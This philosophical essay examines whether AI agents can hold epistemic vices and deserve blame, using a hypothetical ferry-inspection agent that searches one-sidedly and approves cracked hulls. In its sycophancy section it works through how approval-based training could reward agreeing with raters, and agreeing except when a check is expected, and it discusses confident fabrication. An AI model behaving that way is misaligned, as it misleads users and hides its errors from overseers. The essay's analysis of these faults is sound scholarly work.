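Ma and Valton think that AI systems may lack an excuse that people often have. People have limited memory and time and face more information than they can process, so they have to use shortcuts such as generalisations about groups. If nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, these limits excuse some bad beliefs. AI systems work faster and remember more. Ma and Valton add that, at least in principle, such systems are less prone to many reasoning errors, including confirmation bias, or not prone to them at all. If responsibility grows as these limits shrink, AI systems may be more responsible for their beliefs than people are.

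They suggest that AI systems might have more positive duties too. Nobody expects a person to draw every conclusion that follows from her beliefs. Someone who learned years ago that Tuvalu is low-lying might be forgiven for not thinking of it when she reads about rising seas. An agent with both facts in its current history would find it harder to explain why it never connected them.

Ma and Valton's 2023 claim about confirmation bias does not hold in general. Experiments by Jhaveri and by Xiao and Yu have since found many models that favour a hypothesis in their tests or searches. Opus 5 can resist a user's wrong suggestion, but that does not show that AI systems in general can. Ma and Valton concede in a footnote that AI systems also take shortcuts to save time and computing power.

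Their argument about speed is stronger. A surveyor with one afternoon to inspect a ship may reasonably leave some planks unchecked. The ferry agent could have run a second search in seconds and had most of its budget left, so if it can be blamed at all, lack of time doesn't excuse it.

However, being fast does not make an agent good at deciding how to use its time. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents didn't seem to grasp what a limit of several days meant, and rushed through work for which they had ample time. A person who has plenty of time but judges poorly how to use it may also have an excuse, depending on whether she could have judged better. It would be better to ask which limit caused a mistake than to treat limits, as Ma and Valton do, as a single quantity that people have more of than machines. An agent that can't tell a weak test from a strong one might have an excuse,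 even though a shortage of time rarely gives it one.

The prompt experiments help distinguish inability from mere failure. One added sentence made GLM-5 much more accurate, so it could evidently have handled the question better than it did. We would say the same of a surveyor who checked the welds properly as soon as someone reminded him to. MiniMax got worse with the same sentence, which suggests that it had trouble weighing conflicting evidence, not just remembering to look for it. But evidence that a reminder would have worked also counts against the ferry company and the developer, either of which could have added the sentence to the agent's instructions.

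Agents also have limits that people don't. The ferry agent can't walk down to the dock to look at the hull, so it has to rely on what its tools can reach and what its user tells it. Suppose the company tells it that the inspection files are fictional and part of a training exercise, when they are real. The agent reads about the cracked welds, treats them as part of the exercise, and approves the vessels. At first it has a good excuse, because it had no reason to doubt what it was told. But if it then notices that the files contain the registration numbers of real ferries, the excuse becomes much weaker, because it now has a reason to check and could settle the matter with one search.

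In FitzPatrick's terms, the question is whether we could reasonably have expected the agent to correct its ignorance, given its abilities and opportunities. Its speed gave it the opportunity. Whether it had the ability depends on whether it could see that the registration numbers cast doubt on the company's claims. An agent that saw this and carried on anyway would have little excuse, while one that could not see it would have a fairly good excuse, even if it could have run the search quickly.

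## Epistemic virtues and vices in people and AI systems

The ferry agent's one-sided search could have been a single lapse, or it could have come from a settled tendency to look for whatever its user hopes to hear. People who criticise a belief often have such a tendency in mind. They call the shipowner complacent or the uncle gullible, and seldom ask when he decided to become so. Philosophers call these tendencies epistemic vices, and their good counterparts epistemic virtues. If a vice can count against the person who has it, a belief that expresses it might be blameworthy even if no earlier choice led to it. Blame would then not depend on a knowing wrong in the believer's past, which Rosen's regress requires. Whether an AI system could be at fault in this way depends on what makes a trait a vice, and on whether it matters that somebody else put it there.

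### Reliable faculties and the motive to know

Virtue epistemologists explain knowledge by the knower's good qualities, but they disagree about which qualities those are. Brogaard, in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, describes two traditional camps, one of which is the *virtue reliabilists*. They think the relevant virtues are reliable faculties, such as vision, memory and reasoning, which work much like an athlete's skills. On their view, a lookout with good eyes can know there is a rock ahead even if he is bored and has no particular interest in the truth.

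*Virtue responsibilists* think the virtues are traits of character, such as intellectual humility, courage and perseverance. Lorraine Code, who coined the term in 1987, held that knowledge is true belief that results from epistemically responsible activity. She also thought a knower could tell by introspection what her belief was based on, and James Montmarquet defended a similar approach. In 1996, Linda Zagzebski dropped the introspection requirement and made motive central. She defined a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person" that involves both a characteristic motive and reliable success. For an intellectual virtue, the motive is to be in cognitive contact with reality. A surveyor therefore lacks the virtue if he loves the truth but always misses the cracks, or if he finds them but cares only about his fee.

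Zagzebski objects that reliabilists misuse the word "virtue" by applying it to faculties such as eyesight, which can be excellent without being virtues. That part of the dispute is largely verbal, but faculties and character traits do seem to differ in whether people can be blamed for them. People readily blame a surveyor for being careless, but not for being short-sighted.

Reliabilists have since given character a larger role. Ernest Sosa, who founded the reliabilist camp, now distinguishes several grades of knowledge. The lowest requires only a belief that is true because a reliable faculty produced it in suitable conditions. To know something *full well*, a person must also judge competently whether she is in a position to tell. At dusk she might know full well that the shape ahead is a car, but she should suspend judgement on whether it is black, because dark blue cars look black in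 that light. The ferry agent may have read each page competently, but it failed to judge whether pages found with a slanted query could settle the question. Brogaard argues that Sosa's higher grades require a motive to reach the truth, and that the two camps therefore no longer differ in kind.

In *Epistemic virtue and epistemic responsibility*, Katzoff (2001) thinks the original reliabilist intuitions were sound. Responsibilists tend to derive duties from the virtues, and she argues that several of these supposed duties conflict with a principle of rational belief, which she bases on Bernard Williams's argument against believing at will. This argument doesn't seem to rule out a duty to check a ship's hull, because checking is an act, but a duty to *believe* courageously is harder to make sense of if nobody can adopt a belief at will.

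### Vices as obstacles to knowledge

Quassim Cassam has done the most to turn attention from virtues to vices. In his theory, *obstructivism*, an epistemic vice is a character trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically obstructs gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge, and for which a person is open to blame or other criticism.

Cassam's main example in *The Anatomy of Vice* comes from Thomas Ricks's account of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Senior officers, including Army Chief of Staff Eric Shinseki, argued that pacifying the country would take at least 300,000 troops. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy derided this advice and insisted on fewer than 40,000. If Ricks is right, which Cassam leaves open, Rumsfeld's arrogance prevented him from learning something that Shinseki knew and was trying to tell him. Vices can also make people lose knowledge they already have. Cassam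 imagines an intelligence analyst who knows that Iraq has no weapons of mass destruction, but is gullible enough to change his mind when a clearly untrustworthy source says otherwise.

The word "systematically" matters because a vice can occasionally help. A closed-minded person may hold on to a truth that a clever charlatan would have talked her out of. The requirement that a vice be open to criticism matters because many obstacles to knowledge aren't vices. Insomnia makes people inattentive, but it would be unfair to hold that against them. Cassam does not require a bad motive. Closed-minded people want firm answers instead of confusion, which isn't obviously wrong.

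Cassam (2016), in *Vice Epistemology*, explains why a believer's reasons don't fully explain his belief. In his example, Oliver believes that government agents destroyed the World Trade Center with explosives. His reason is that aircraft impacts couldn't have brought the towers down, which he read on a conspiracy website. This seems like a good reason to him only because he is gullible about such websites and cynical about genuine experts. Oliver can answer fluently if we ask for his reasons, as we would on Hieronymi's account of answerability, but we learn what is wrong with him as an inquirer by noticing what he counts as a reason.

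*Against Obstructivism* presents two objections to Cassam. Some vices may be passive and never obstruct knowledge, and some traits obstruct knowledge but don't deserve criticism because they are immature virtues. For example, a trainee ship surveyor might try so hard to be thorough that he runs out of daylight before he reaches the stern. The paper argues that a theory based on motives can handle both cases, since the trainee's motive is good and a passive vice can still involve a bad one.

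Whether an AI system can have epistemic vices depends partly on this dispute. If vices require bad motives, an AI system can have one only if it has motives. If they require only bad effects and openness to criticism, the condition about bad effects is easy to apply to a machine. One could also combine Cassam's account of vice with Zagzebski's account of virtue, and conclude that a system without motives could never be intellectually virtuous but might still have vices.

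### Acquiring a vice and failing to revise it

Cassam holds that blame requires responsibility, and that responsibility requires control. *Blaming the intellectually vicious* (Tanesini, 2020) explains how Cassam reconciles this with the fact that hardly anyone chooses to become arrogant. He thinks people usually aren't responsible for acquiring a vice, because their characters form in childhood, but are often responsible for failing to revise it, because they can work on themselves. For example, a complacent shipowner can't decide to stop being complacent, but he can make it a rule to have every ship inspected, and his attitude may gradually come to match his conduct.

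Years of indoctrination can leave a man dogmatic and unable to change. Cassam would not blame him for his dogmatism but would still criticise him for it, because it is part of who he is in a way that short sight is not. Since Cassam says little about how to draw this line, Tanesini borrows a test from David Shoemaker. A trait belongs to a person's character if it helps to cause her commitments and cares and fits with their content. Arrogance usually meets both conditions, while short sight does not.

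Heather Battaly has raised a difficulty for Cassam, who counts implicit bias as a vice. Someone might sincerely believe in racial equality but automatically associate a certain group with violence. If her bias doesn't reflect badly on her, Cassam must say that she can be to blame for it anyway, which he has denied is possible. If it does reflect badly on her, even though she rejects it, it is hard to explain why short sight doesn't reflect badly on people who have it.

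Tanesini recommends the first option. The woman can do something about her bias, so she can be to blame for leaving it alone, even if it isn't part of who she is. Likewise, a normally careful shipowner can be to blame for fooling himself once. Klijnman (2025), in *Maintaining Reprehensibility for Epistemic Vice*, would instead treat responsibility for implicit bias as responsibility for conduct that isn't vicious. A drawback of Tanesini's solution is that "vice" then covers two rather different kinds of trait: those a person can be blamed for because she could change them, and those that reflect badly on her whether or not she could. But the distinction is useful for thinking about AI systems, which might meet one condition without the other.

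### Criticism without an earlier choice

Cassam thinks criticizing the indoctrinated man falls short of holding him responsible. Luvisotto thinks such criticism can itself be a way of holding him responsible. On her attributability account, people are responsible for a belief insofar as it displays their *evaluative orientation*, which is roughly how they see things, given what they value. They need not have chosen that orientation or been able to have a different one.

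In her main example, from Proust, the narrator's parents have had a diplomat, the Marquis de Norpois, to dinner. Norpois thinks it would have been unseemly to ask the Comte de Paris a certain question. The father calls him trite, while the mother sees his simplicity as a sign of good breeding. They are judging Norpois for what he believes, since they could say the same of him if he had held this opinion but asked the question anyway. Yet his opinion may be well supported and even true, it wrongs nobody, and his hosts have no right to demand that he become less conventional. If responsibility were only a matter of broken norms and legitimate demands, they could not hold him responsible for anything here.

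Luvisotto argues that a belief can display someone's values, even though beliefs are supposed to follow the evidence, because people with the same evidence differ in what they notice and in how much they think it proves. Two people might both conclude that a man is married, one because he wears a ring and the other because his shirt is carefully but not professionally ironed. Only the person who relied on the shirt could be accused of being old-fashioned.

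The shipowner fits this account well. Suppose a carpenter tells two shipowners that their hulls look worn. One thinks of the passengers and is alarmed, while the other thinks of the repair bill and finds the remark vague. The second owner's confidence in his ship shows how little he cares about the passengers. The fault lies in how he weighs the remark, so we don't need to trace it to an earlier decision to be callous or to anything else in his past.

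The sceptic objected that this only grades a mind, as one might grade apples. Luvisotto points out that such judgements hurt, and also offers a principled way to distinguish them from grades. A judgement of responsibility concerns what a person's conduct or belief shows about her values. Intrusive thoughts caused by obsessive-compulsive disorder show nothing about a person's values, so the account doesn't make people responsible for every thought they have. If the sceptic asks why expressing one's values should make one responsible, Luvisotto answers that one could equally ask why controlling something should, and each side has to stop explaining at some point.

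Those who require control have a slight advantage, though, because they can appeal to fairness. Luvisotto answers that attributability involves no penalties, only attitudes such as admiration, disappointment and contempt. But contempt can hurt more than a fine, so the question of fairness remains even when nobody imposes a sanction. Her account seems strongest where the response is mild, as it is with Norpois.

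Luvisotto says that these responses occur only between fellow human beings, which would exclude the ferry agent. But most of her account doesn't depend on this restriction. It requires a believer whose values affect what it treats as a good reason. The agent certainly treated some things as better reasons than others when it gave one line to the cracked welds. It is harder to say whether this displayed values. A consistent pattern across many topics and users would make that more plausible, but a sceptic could reply that a river also behaves consistently without valuing anything.

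### Virtues judged by behaviour

One way to avoid such questions is to define virtues by behavior. In *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, Van Eyghen (2025) asks how algorithms compare with people if having an intellectual virtue just means behaving as a virtuous person would. He argues that algorithms can probably perceive with less bias than people and think with fewer stereotypes, which would make them more accurate at visual tasks and fairer. He expects people to have a lasting advantage in creativity and intellectual autonomy.

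The first half of this assessment describes what algorithms might achieve, but actual ones can fall well short, as COMPAS did in scoring Brisha Borden and Vernon Prater. The assessment's two halves roughly match the two theories of virtue. Unbiased perception is the sort of virtue reliabilists have in mind, and a machine can have it in much the way that a good camera does. Autonomy is closer to the responsibilist's virtues, since it involves making up one's own mind when it would be easier to go along with someone else.

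Marchal and colleagues take a similar functional approach to what people should require of AI agents. They ask for truthfulness, humility about the limits of what the agent knows, and a disposition to pursue accuracy and revise beliefs. They argue that an agent that reliably behaves in these ways serves the same purpose as a virtuous person, "regardless of their internal states". They also want agents to be able to state when their conclusions would no longer hold. If the ferry agent had said that its verdict depended on the welds being intact, the company would have known what to check.

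Humility, even in this functional sense, takes more than accurate estimates of confidence. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that answers 50 questions with 70 per cent confidence and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it states every answer flatly, a user who trusts it will be misled 15 times without warning.

Marchal and colleagues think current agents lack the third virtue, the disposition to pursue accuracy. These agents don't question their assumptions or look for evidence against them on their own initiative. When an agent checks that a citation exists, it does so for some further purpose, such as meeting the criteria its developers use to reward it.

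Zagzebski's theory explains why someone might doubt that such an agent's good behaviour shows virtue. If it checks its sources only because training rewarded it for doing so, it resembles the surveyor who cares only about his fee. We may be glad to have him without thinking him conscientious.

The missing motive also has practical consequences. A surveyor who works only for the fee will look for cracks as long as somebody pays him to find them, but may stop if the owner starts paying for clean reports, while one who cares about the truth is more likely to keep looking. A functionalist can therefore accommodate much of what is right in the objection by requiring that the good behaviour continue even when a false answer would be rewarded more than a true one. An agent that met this requirement across many situations would behave much like one with a motive to know. Someone could still insist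 that it doesn't value truth for its own sake, but it would be hard to say how its behaviour would differ if it did.

The fact that training produced a behaviour isn't a good objection to counting it as an AI system's intellectual virtue. Aristotle thought that people acquire intellectual virtues mainly through teaching, and Brogaard notes that responsibilists allow knowledge to come from acts that imitate those of virtuous people. Apprentices start by copying their masters' thoroughness, and the important thing is whether they come to understand why it matters.

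### Sycophancy as a test case

A sycophantic AI system agrees with users, or flatters them, more than the evidence supports. Being polite or agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. A user's opinion can be evidence, so a fair test of sycophancy needs user opinions that carry little weight as evidence.

The unsure user's wrong suggestion in Xiao and Yu's experiments comes close to this. By that test, MiniMax M2.5 looks more sycophantic than GPT-5.6 Sol. MiniMax often seemed to adopt the suggestion even after opening a document that supported the right answer, whereas Sol's main fault was in how it searched. But MiniMax might just be bad at weighing documents. Some models showed no detectable effect, so the tendency doesn't seem inevitable in language models.

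DeVilling suggests how training could produce such behaviour. Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People pick the better answer in each of many pairs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. DeVilling argues that people tend to prefer full, confident answers to admissions of ignorance, so models learn to sound as if they know, and a model that makes up a delivery date for a parcel it can't track is "working as trained".

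This argument rests on incentives rather than measurement, and it is more about making things up confidently than about agreeing with users. DeVilling's claim that truth makes no difference to the reward also goes too far, since raters will presumably mark down mistakes they spot. But a simple calculation shows how the same incentives could favour sycophancy even if raters sometimes check.

Suppose raters ask a model 1,000 questions and already have an opinion on each. Their opinions are right on 700 questions and wrong on 300. They check one answer in five, and approve a checked answer only if it is true. They approve an unchecked answer only if it agrees with their opinion. The model can answer every question correctly.

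| What the model does | Answers approved | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right answer | 700 + 60 = 760 | 1,000 |
| Always agrees with the rater | 700 + 240 = 940 | 700 |
| Agrees unless it can tell that the rater will check | 700 + 300 = 1,000 | 760 |

In this case, training on approval would favour always agreeing over always being accurate, unless raters checked more than half of the answers. It would favour the third policy most, and a developer who looked only at the checked answers would find nothing wrong with that policy.

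Sycophancy is a vice even though a sycophantic model has, in one sense, succeeded by doing what earned approval. Flattery is likewise a fault in an adviser, even when it wins a courtier a title.

Reliabilism gives a less obvious result, because if the model's users were experts who were right 95 per cent of the time, agreeing with them would be a very reliable way to reach true answers. On Sosa's account, this still wouldn't be an intellectual virtue of the model, because its answers would be true because of the users' competence and the credit would belong to them. With less knowledgeable users, the same habit would produce far more errors.

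Sycophancy meets the first half of Cassam's definition because it systematically obstructs knowledge. In the example, the model that always agrees corrects none of the raters' 300 mistakes. However, this model has the right answers and doesn't give them, so the fault is in its output. Sycophancy is a fault of *belief* only when the user's opinion affects what the agent concludes.

The second half of the definition is harder to apply, because it depends on whether sycophancy reflects badly on the model or is a mere defect, like short sight. Suppose a model, whenever asked, says that it values honesty and criticises flattery. By Shoemaker's test, its sycophancy might then conflict with what it endorses, as implicit bias does in a sincere egalitarian. But most users would like to hear a model praise honesty, so the statement could itself be sycophantic. DeVilling would say that such a model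 is indifferent to truth, and would compare its output to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech meant to make an impression without regard to how things are. If this indifference affected everything the model did, it would be much closer to a character trait than to a defect.

The best evidence of whether a model's sycophancy is a vice would be how the model behaves when honesty is likely to lose it approval. If it usually tells users unwelcome truths and lapses only in certain kinds of conversation, its sycophancy looks like a defect in an otherwise honest system. If it is honest only when users seem to want honesty, "vice" fits better, provided the model has anything like cares or commitments. If it has none, the trait is still harmful, but the model isn't blameworthy for it.

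### Training as manipulation

Even a deep-seated trait might not count against an AI system if its developers put it there. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that designing a machine is like covertly manipulating a person. The argument, which he makes about moral responsibility for actions, goes roughly like this:

1. If someone secretly implants desires and beliefs in a person so that she will choose what he wants, she isn't responsible for her choice, even though she acts on her own desires.
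2. A machine's designers give it its goals, and its ways of judging how to reach them, so that it will do what they want.
3. The machine has no source of values outside this design.
4. So the machine isn't responsible for its choices.

On this argument, having limited options doesn't always excuse a person. Suppose a man secretly prevents his neighbour from doing anything except harm a third person, but leaves her free to decide how. She may still be to blame if she really wanted to harm that person. She has an excuse only if the man tampered with her ability to want anything else. By the same reasoning, a cap on the ferry agent's searches wouldn't excuse its bias, but a trained leaning towards welcome answers might.

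Courtenage has to explain why companies aren't excused too, since their founders design them for a purpose. He says a company is made up of people, whose wills are not products of its design and who can bring new values into it. A machine has developers and users, but they aren't parts of it.

The obvious reply is that people don't choose what shapes them either. Parents and teachers instil values deliberately, often before a child can notice or object. Courtenage partly accepts this. He cites Michael Garnett's view that a person can be free enough to be responsible as long as other people's influence on her stays below some threshold, and concedes that a machine with a sufficiently general design might be responsible too. His example is a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how. Given this concession, a machine's design excuses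 it only to the extent that the design is specific and controlling.

Language models are difficult to place on this scale. Their developers control the training closely and can repeat it until they like the result, which no parent can do. But the training is very general, and nobody designed the ferry agent to approve ferries. Manipulators normally want the outcome they produce, and developers who are trying to make their models honest presumably didn't want sycophancy, so sycophancy is a poor example of manipulation. Still, an accidental influence can be just as hard to escape as an intended one. A surveyor whom a cult has brainwashed into trusting welds is no freer if the cult was trying to teach him something else.

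The comparison with upbringing also assumes that an ordinary upbringing is enough to make people responsible for how they think. *Charging Others With Epistemic Vice* (2016) argues that few people have the conditions they need to develop into responsible epistemic agents. If so, the likeness between training and upbringing might be a reason to blame people less rather than to blame AI systems more.

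Courtenage's argument is about control, so it weakens attributability much less. Luvisotto accepts that upbringing can affect what a belief shows about a person, so that the same opinion might show kindness in one person and simple-mindedness in another. But she doesn't think this puts people's beliefs beyond criticism. If AI systems have values at all, a belief that would show greed in a person might show servility in an agent trained to please, and both would be faults in a ship inspector.

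### Noticing and correcting a bias

A person who discovers that she is prejudiced can no longer put all the blame on her parents. Courtenage argues that an AI system would not become responsible for its bias in the same way, even if it discovered the bias and could do something about it, because any change it made to itself would rest on standards that came from its original design. It could therefore never escape its designers' manipulation.

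This asks for more than people can do. A woman who grew up in a bigoted household may later reject its bigotry because of a sense of fairness that she also learned there. She needs some standards that conflict with her prejudice, wherever they came from, and the ability to act on them. If that makes the improvement hers, it is hard to see why an AI agent's correction of its own bias couldn't be its own, provided it too had standards of its own to act on.

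Cassam distinguishes between acquiring a vice and revising it. The ferry agent had no part in acquiring its leaning, and it can't retrain its own weights. But a person can't quickly rebuild her character either, and Cassam thinks it is enough that she can do so indirectly. An agent with a memory file could revise its leaning indirectly too, by adding an instruction to search for unfavourable evidence first whenever a user seems to hope for a particular answer. A man who knows he is gullible does something similar when he makes it a rule never to sign a contract on the day he first sees it.

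This sort of control requires awareness of the vice and a motive to change it. Cassam allows that someone who lacks these can still be to blame if that is her own fault. That may be right about Rumsfeld, who could have failed to notice his arrogance because it made him dismiss everyone who pointed it out. The idea is hard to apply to an AI system whose developers never gave it a chance to see how its answers vary between users.

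A person or an AI system can admit a bias without having noticed it. In a 2024 exchange that DeVilling reports, a model with no access to a clock told a user that it was 3:47 in the afternoon in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that it had no such access and asked whether it was sure, the model immediately agreed and apologised. It may have recognised its mistake, or it may only have been agreeing with the user again. One could test this by challenging the model in the same way when it has good grounds for a correct answer. If it apologises just as readily, its apologies are no evidence that it recognises its mistakes.

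Apologies also have a social purpose. Piovarchy, in *Vice epistemology, norm-maintenance and epistemic evasiveness*, argues that people's willingness to take responsibility for their bad beliefs matters because responses to violations help to maintain norms. A person who always has an excuse weakens the norm she broke. An agent that apologises every time but repeats the mistake in its next conversation isn't evasive in that way, though its apologies do little to maintain the norm.

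AI systems may have one advantage over people here. An adviser who knows what his employer hopes to hear can't forget it and think the matter through again. A research agent could, if its tools allow, give the same question to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the user's remark, and compare the two conclusions. If they matched, it would have some evidence that the remark hadn't swayed it. If the fresh copy called the ferries unsafe, the agent would have a specific reason to distrust its own favourable verdict and could easily follow it up. Its training would be much less of an excuse if it understood this and reported the welcome answer anyway, because it would be pushing its doubts aside as Clifford's shipowner did.

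## What epistemic blame is, and who could deserve it for an AI system's error

Suppose the ferry company finds out how its research agent reached its verdict. The company could conclude that the search was one-sided and the confidence unjustified without blaming the agent. Philosophers disagree about what blame adds to such a judgment.

Cameron Boult's survey *Epistemic Blame* treats epistemic blame as blame for an intellectual failing as such, which is not quite the same as blame for a belief. In one of its examples, Tara, fed up with the world, decides that there is no point in respecting other people's feelings. Her sister blames her for thinking so, but mainly on moral grounds. In another, Max inquires into Prince Harry's love life by reading unreliable tabloids, and his colleague Susan blames him. He has done nothing immoral, and her complaint is as much about how he inquires as about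 what he believes. If the ferry agent can be blamed at all, it can be blamed both morally and epistemically. Its error put passengers in danger, and its search would have been just as bad if no one had been at risk.

### What blame adds to a bad mark

A person can judge a belief unjustified without caring about it. Boult (2020), in *There is a Distinctively Epistemic Kind of Blame*, gives the example of Bob, who has no good reason to think there are 799 motes of dust on his desk. Bob's belief is clearly unjustified, but hardly anyone would blame him for it. R. J. Wallace explains the difference by comparing blame with valuing. Someone who says she values opera but feels nothing at the prospect of a night at the Met probably only judges that opera is valuable. Likewise, a person who blames someone is *engaged* by what he did, and doesn't merely think there is reason to be.

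Many philosophers think that blame, unlike evaluation, also requires standing. The blamer should not be guilty of the same fault or have contributed to it, and the fault should be her business. Suppose a manager at the ferry company told the agent that he hoped for a favourable report. He would have little standing to blame the agent for a bias he encouraged, but his judgement that the search was one-sided would be as correct as anyone else's.

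Wallace thinks that engagement consists of emotions such as resentment and indignation. This is a problem for epistemic blame. Few people would resent Max for his tabloids, or a friend for thinking that his lottery ticket must win because he hasn't won for ages. Either people don't really blame one another for such things, or blame can be less emotional than Wallace thinks.

### Four accounts of epistemic blame

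Until recently, most epistemologists took the emotional view for granted. Lindsay Rettler, for example, holds that people blame others for their beliefs by feeling resentment or indignation. The usual objection is that people can blame someone without feeling much, as when they read about a burglary in the newspaper. The view is also of little help in deciding whether the ferry agent is blameworthy. The passengers might well be furious with it, but people get furious with printers too, so their fury wouldn't show that the agent deserved it.

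Jessica Brown replaces the emotion with a desire, adapting George Sher's theory of moral blame. On her account, the blamer believes that someone has culpably broken an epistemic norm and wants him not to have done so. This belief and desire together dispose her to reproach him, to be upset, or to ask for his reasons. Boult's *The Significance of Epistemic Blame* (2021) presents two counterexamples. Tim rebukes his old roommate and rival Bob for believing the tabloids but secretly enjoys it whenever Bob does, so he seems to blame Bob without having the desire. A mother thinks her son is to blame for not studying properly for an exam and wishes he had, but she only feels sad, so she seems to have the desire without blaming him. Brown can say that Tim's desire is weak, or that his rivalry outweighs it, but neither reply helps with the mother.

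The ferry company wishes that its agent had searched properly, so on Brown's account, whether it blames the agent would depend mostly on whether it believes the agent was culpable. The account explains what that belief leads to, but not when an agent is culpable.

Boult starts from T. M. Scanlon's idea that blame changes a relationship. If Terrence promised to meet a friend at the airport and never turned up, she may stop taking him at his word, or stop taking pleasure in his successes. Scanlon thinks her blame consists of such changes and her judgement that Terrence fell short of what friends should be to each other. Boult extends this to what he calls the general epistemic relationship. Members of an epistemic community normally intend to believe one another unless they have good reason not to, and each expects the others to be worth believing. To blame someone epistemically is to judge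 that he has fallen short of this ideal and to change one's intentions or expectations accordingly, typically by trusting him less on that subject.

People can fall short of the ideal as speakers, by being dogmatic, hasty or prone to wishful thinking, and also as listeners. In an example from Miranda Fricker, Herbert disregards what Marge says because he thinks women are irrational, and Boult thinks Marge can blame him epistemically as well as morally. The ferry agent might have failed in both ways. The company has reason to stop trusting what the agent says about safety, though perhaps not about timetables. If the agent gave the cracked welds only one line because a deckhand had reported them, the deckhand also has grounds for complaint.

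Wallace objects that an account like Scanlon's "leaves the blame out of blame". Boult admits that his own account has some odd results. If he sees a supermarket cashier make a foolish mistake in reasoning and decides to trust her a little less, he counts as blaming her. He thinks this is worth accepting for an account that covers mild cases as well as serious ones. The account also makes it less puzzling that people blame one another for beliefs they can't control, since even a belief someone didn't choose can show what he is like as an inquirer, and so how far to trust him.

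Adam Piovarchy asks instead what blame is for. He adapts Manuel Vargas's view that moral blame helps people become responsive to moral reasons. At first they behave well to avoid disapproval, and gradually they come to see the reasons for themselves. According to Cardiff University's *Can People Be Epistemically Blameworthy?* (2023), which summarises Piovarchy's view, epistemic blame shows that the blamer cares about a norm and penalises the person who broke it. The penalty is usually mild, such as disappointment, criticism or a loss of trust, because intellectual faults seldom have a victim. Even so, the prospect of it encourages people to follow their evidence.

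This gives epistemic blame an obvious value, though critics can ask whether teaching or encouragement would work better. It also suggests a practical test for AI systems, which is whether blaming them makes them better inquirers.

### Whether evaluation already does the work

*Scepticism about epistemic blame* (2023) argues that there is no distinctively epistemic kind of blame. Its first argument is that evaluation already does everything epistemic blame is supposed to do, at least on one prominent view of the social role of evaluation. Its second is that no existing theory gives a plausible account of the force of epistemic blame or of the practices that could express it. One natural way to fill in the first argument is to say that people call beliefs unjustified partly to keep track of whose word to rely on. Trusting someone less is then part of taking one's own evaluation seriously, and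 calling it blame adds nothing. Antti Kauppinen also denies that reducing trust is blame, but he thinks that people hold one another to account by doing it.

Earlier sceptics, such as Dougherty, argued that when an intellectual failing has moral or practical stakes, any blame for it is moral or practical, and when it has none, blame is inappropriate. Boult replies that a failing can also matter epistemically, because it damages the relationship in which people rely on one another for information. This answers Dougherty's dilemma, but not the newer objection that we already track that damage through evaluation.

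Consider two surveyors who each pass a cracked hull as sound. The first used a gauge that its maker had calibrated wrongly, and the second didn't bother to look below the waterline. The company stops relying on both, but it will trust the first again as soon as he has a new gauge. The second has to show that he will take more care, and until he does, his colleagues may stop bringing him difficult cases or be short with him when he offers an opinion. This seems to be more than a negative evaluation, though a sceptic can say that the company responds to both surveyors in the same way and only evaluates them differently. If the sceptic calls the harsher treatment "evaluation taken seriously", the dispute is mostly about a word. That treatment does require, though, that we could expect the second surveyor to take care.

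### Shameful beliefs

Hazlett (2024), in *From Doxastic Blame to Doxastic Shame*, tries to avoid the problem of responsibility. He accepts that people can be to blame only for what they are responsible for, and takes no view on whether they are ever responsible for their beliefs. He argues that beliefs can be shameful either way. Something is shameful only if it violates a legitimate expectation, and a person can violate one through no fault of her own. Hazlett describes a distinguished historian who arrives to give a lecture and finds she has innocently forgotten some basic facts about her subject. She is ashamed, and he thinks she is right to be, even though she has done nothing wrong.

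His main example is the belief that white Americans face more discrimination than other Americans. He argues that this belief is shameful because it is absurd, shows intellectual weaknesses such as laziness or gullibility, and puts the believer in the company of white supremacists. It can be shameful even if most of the blame belongs to the politicians and journalists who misled the believer.

Shame doesn't improve beliefs in quite the way it improves conduct. Someone who is ashamed of eating her children's sweets can stop eating them, but someone who is ashamed of a belief has usually begun to doubt it already. Hazlett thinks the *fear* of shame does more to improve beliefs. A person who worries that her belief might be shameful has a reason to find out, and to find out she has to look into whether it is true.

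The ferry company could legitimately expect its agent not to bury a report of cracked welds. But Hazlett holds that shame is by nature directed at oneself, and a language model probably cannot feel anything about itself. The company might still get some of the benefit of shame by telling the agent to consider, before it reports, which omission would most embarrass it in front of a marine engineer.

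People can feel the shame more literally. Hazlett imagines a member of an Australian delegation who sleeps while her colleagues wreck the hotel bar, and is rightly ashamed the next morning to belong to the group. An engineer who joined the developer last month might feel the same about the ferry report, even though she had no part in training the agent. If so, it can make sense for someone to be ashamed of an AI system's error when no person was to blame for it.

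### Blaming an agent and giving up on a thermometer

A harbourmaster who finds that his thermometer reads four degrees too high stops relying on it, but he doesn't blame it. If the ferry company merely stops relying on its AI agent, it may not be blaming the agent either.

Boult distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them, as a compulsive gambler relies on a sports team to win. Trust involves both predicting that someone will be reliable and holding him to it. Not every loss of trust is blame. Someone who discovers that a friend knows less than she had thought will lower her expectations without blaming him. Boult says that lowering expectations counts as blame only when it results from a judgement that the other person has *done* something to impair the relationship.

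Boult's account therefore depends on who can be in the relationship. He describes an epistemic agent as someone who can care whether her beliefs and actions are epistemically justified, but he leaves open who belongs to the epistemic community. A thermometer clearly doesn't belong, but a research agent might if it checked its evidence carefully even when a careless answer would earn it more approval.

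People often blame others privately, and may even blame the dead, who cannot understand criticism, accept it or change. This suggests that blame does not require a target that can do these things. Boult suspects that people who condemn someone like Leopold II often only judge him blameworthy, but allows that they may also blame him in a detached way. Leopold, however, could have understood his critics while he was alive. Blame seems to depend on whether the target could have recognised, when it went wrong, the reasons that its critics now give. The ferry agent may well have been able to recognise that a search for favourable evidence finds favourable evidence, since a language model can usually explain this when asked.

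Actually accepting criticism matters less, because people who refuse to admit their faults are no less blameworthy for refusing. But the capacity to accept criticism must include the ability to reject it when it is wrong. An agent that apologised to every critic, including the mistaken ones, would accept criticism only in the sense that criticism changed its behaviour.

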